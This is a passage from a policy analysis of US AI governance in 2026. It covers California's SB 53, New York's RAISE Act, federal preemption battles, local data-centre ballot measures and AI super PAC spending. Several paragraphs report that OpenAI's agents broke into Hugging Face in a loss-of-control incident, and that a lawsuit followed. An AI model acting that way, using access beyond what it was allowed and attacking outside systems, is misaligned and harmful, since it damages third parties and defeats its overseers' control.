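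Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster were all in SB 1047, which the sponsors put in front of Newsom before he appointed any researchers. This is better evidence of influence than any British group has for a law in force. The researchers' report could also explain parts of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits the report with the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks what they say about them. The report probably also made it easier for Newsom to sign a law containing the sponsors' ideas.

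### Enforcement in California and New York

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can enforce the other duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, the public will see anonymised summaries of incidents, McGuireWoods (2025) notes.

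SB 53 did badly in its first serious test, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report. The law generally counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. Wiener told Pho's outlet that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. An outside audit might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment.

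Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, but under laws older and broader than SB 53. He alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from its risky practices. Giving up those profits could cost the company much more than an SB 53 penalty. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The suit does not settle the Midas Project's separate accusation under SB 53.

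Two days later California published recommendations for further laws, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Wiener had predicted in February that audits might return under the next governor. The hack has made their return more likely than when his sponsors were arguing for audits in the abstract.

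New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. As first passed, the bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The signed version kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than California's, and created an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Once the duties begin in January 2027, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

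AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York law with those of California and Illinois as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They require companies to disclose information, but none gives a state the power to stop a training run, which is what PauseAI and ControlAI want.

### The fight over federal limits on state laws

Many AI companies would rather have one national rule than fifty state ones. In August students occupied the Washington office of OpenAI, which has pushed to stop states from writing their own AI laws, according to Common Dreams. In May 2025 congressional leaders considered a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws and put it in a budget bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office.

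The opponents included Common Sense Media (which campaigns on children's use of technology), the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions), the consumer group Public Citizen, and Encode. They disagree about which danger should take priority, but each had state laws it wanted to keep or pass. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

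That margin exaggerates the campaign's strength, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was lost. The outcome depended more on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) calls her instrumental in stopping the ban. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz but then abandoned it, saying it would let technology companies keep exploiting children and artists. Child-safety groups had made that argument to her, but Tennessee also has a music industry and a state law protecting singers from AI imitations. In addition, attorneys general and governors of both parties wanted to keep their own powers.

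The next attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed. Bonta and 35 other attorneys general signed a letter opposing it. On 11 December 2025 Trump tried without Congress, issuing an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president cannot cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

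EPIC may be right about the law, but states can back down before a court decides. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. In May 2026, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the act with a version that EPIC believes removed important safety and testing requirements. The governor had doubted the original from the start, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

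Republican leaders have also considered attaching limits on state laws to a package of children's online safety bills (PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*). This would strain the coalition, because child-safety groups would have to oppose bills they want to protect state laws on frontier AI.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered the AI safety groups a similar bargain in a discussion draft. It would have stopped states from regulating how AI is built for three years, and in return required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Campaigners would have gained at the national level the audits they lost in California, but the federal duties would also have expired after three years. Doug Fiefia,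 a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed making federal law a minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. EPIC had asked for much the same, but Obernolte has not agreed to the change. The simplest explanation for Trahan's shift is the election sixteen days earlier, which gave her party a House majority and made her less dependent on him.

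The coalition's achievement so far is keeping Congress from overriding the states. It has the strongest claim to credit for the first victory, because its members had access to Blackburn and she repeated one of their arguments. The attorneys general have at least as strong a claim to the second as the coalition does.

### Data centres

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states supported limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Early counts had shown about 33. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and traces the movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from an xAI site.

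About 77% of voters in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, approved a ban on large data centres, and the developer had already withdrawn its zoning request under local pressure, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a group seeking a statewide limit, had drafted the text. Residents needed 212 valid signatures to put it on the ballot. Their first submission fell short, so they collected more in the hours before the deadline and finished with 229. In nearby Sunbury, voters blocked a $2 billion data centre that Amazon had planned.

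These campaigns have the clearest influence of any in America, because residents asked for the rule and voted it into law themselves. Officials who resist can lose their jobs. Voters in Piqua removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a Meta project (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*).

Local and environmental groups have prevented more of what companies planned to do than the groups that target AI itself. Stop AI briefly delayed OpenAI's staff, but no campaign is known to have halted a training run. Local campaigners have an advantage because a town can refuse a building permit, while no public body in America can refuse permission to train a model.

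The effect on AI development is much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects. Those projects total 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts companies expected to bring online by 2027. Many of the measures last only 180 days or apply only to data centers above 25 megawatts, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fall below that threshold.

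Companies can also build elsewhere. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Owners of existing data centres may gain, since they face fewer new competitors. Local refusals therefore may not add up to a pause in AI development, but they can still serve the residents, who wanted to protect their farmland and electricity bills. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the campaign in Upper Sandusky, says she is not against AI in general.

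Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law to halt data centre construction nationwide and has called for a pause on AI development until workers have a safety net, Futurism reports. The heads of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the American Federation of Teachers appeared beside him. After the election, he cited the local results when he called for a national ban.

The pause Sanders proposes would end under very different conditions from PauseAI's. A government could meet his conditions by generously supporting people who lose their jobs, without making any model safer.

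Congress shows little sign of adopting either proposal. Winning Democrats who campaigned against data centres disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted companies to pay for their own electricity, some wanted local approval or an end to tax breaks, and only a few wanted a full moratorium, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted in Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026).

The backlash has won concessions short of a ban. In March, as opposition and power prices rose, the White House got AI companies to sign voluntary pledges to build their own power plants. It also advised Congress to let local authorities decide where data centres go, though it wanted to take other powers over AI from the states (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott courted the industry for years before ordering a pause.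 He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium.

### Money and results in the November 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, the main recipient of Anthropic's political donations, wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more.

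Federal filings show less spending than the networks' own totals. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from committees that favour regulation, including some outside Public First. The filings cover direct spending for or against candidates, so the networks' totals presumably include other costs. Supporters of regulation spent more by either measure.

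Leading the Future had 41 of its 48 candidates elected, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. The table shows the contested general elections that Gage lists.

| Who received the money | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's Republicans | None | South Carolina (Senate), Montana 1st, North Carolina 1st |
| Public First's Democrats | Colorado 8th, Ohio 7th, Pennsylvania 7th | None |
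| Public First's Republicans | Nebraska (Senate) | Texas 9th, Texas 35th, Alabama 2nd, Florida 25th |

The candidates' party explains these results better than the money does. All three Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and voters had other reasons to punish Republicans, including petrol prices and the war with Iran. Two smaller committees attacked 11 politicians friendly to the industry, and all 11 lost, but nearly all of them were Republicans too.

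The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain a supporter.

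A donor can also back candidates who would have won anyway. Public First supported both Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado and are now going to Congress. They will matter to AI policy whether or not that support decided their races.

It is also unclear how much voters cared. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. In a New York Times and Siena survey, the subject ranked 19th among issues, according to *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze. Both can be true, because a voter asked only about AI may call it important and still rank other issues higher. The column adds that Democrats running for governor did better if they had not supported data centre bans, though candidates in states that were harder to win may have been more likely to support a ban.

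The industry's behaviour is better evidence that public opinion had turned. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept analysis which found that, by late October, the industry's two largest political networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. That count includes Public First, but Sam Altman also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

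### The federal position in December 2026

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats will need Republican support even before a bill reaches the president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

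President Trump has given mixed signals. In September he dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", which PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) praised. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Voluntary pledges would fit all these statements except perhaps the first. A law requiring audits might not fit them, and he could veto it.

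In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos raised fears of faster cyberattacks, Trump administration officials discussed making developers get government clearance before releasing some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Campaigners had asked for such a system for years, but officials began discussing it because of Mythos.

No American official appears to have publicly credited any protest, including Irreplaceable's walkout two weeks before the election, with influencing a decision on AI. Research has received slightly more credit, since California's lawmakers based SB 53 on a report, but Newsom had commissioned that report himself. Officials more often cite voters or incidents. Sanders used the local votes to argue for a halt he already supported, and Bonta sued over an attack that OpenAI had disclosed.
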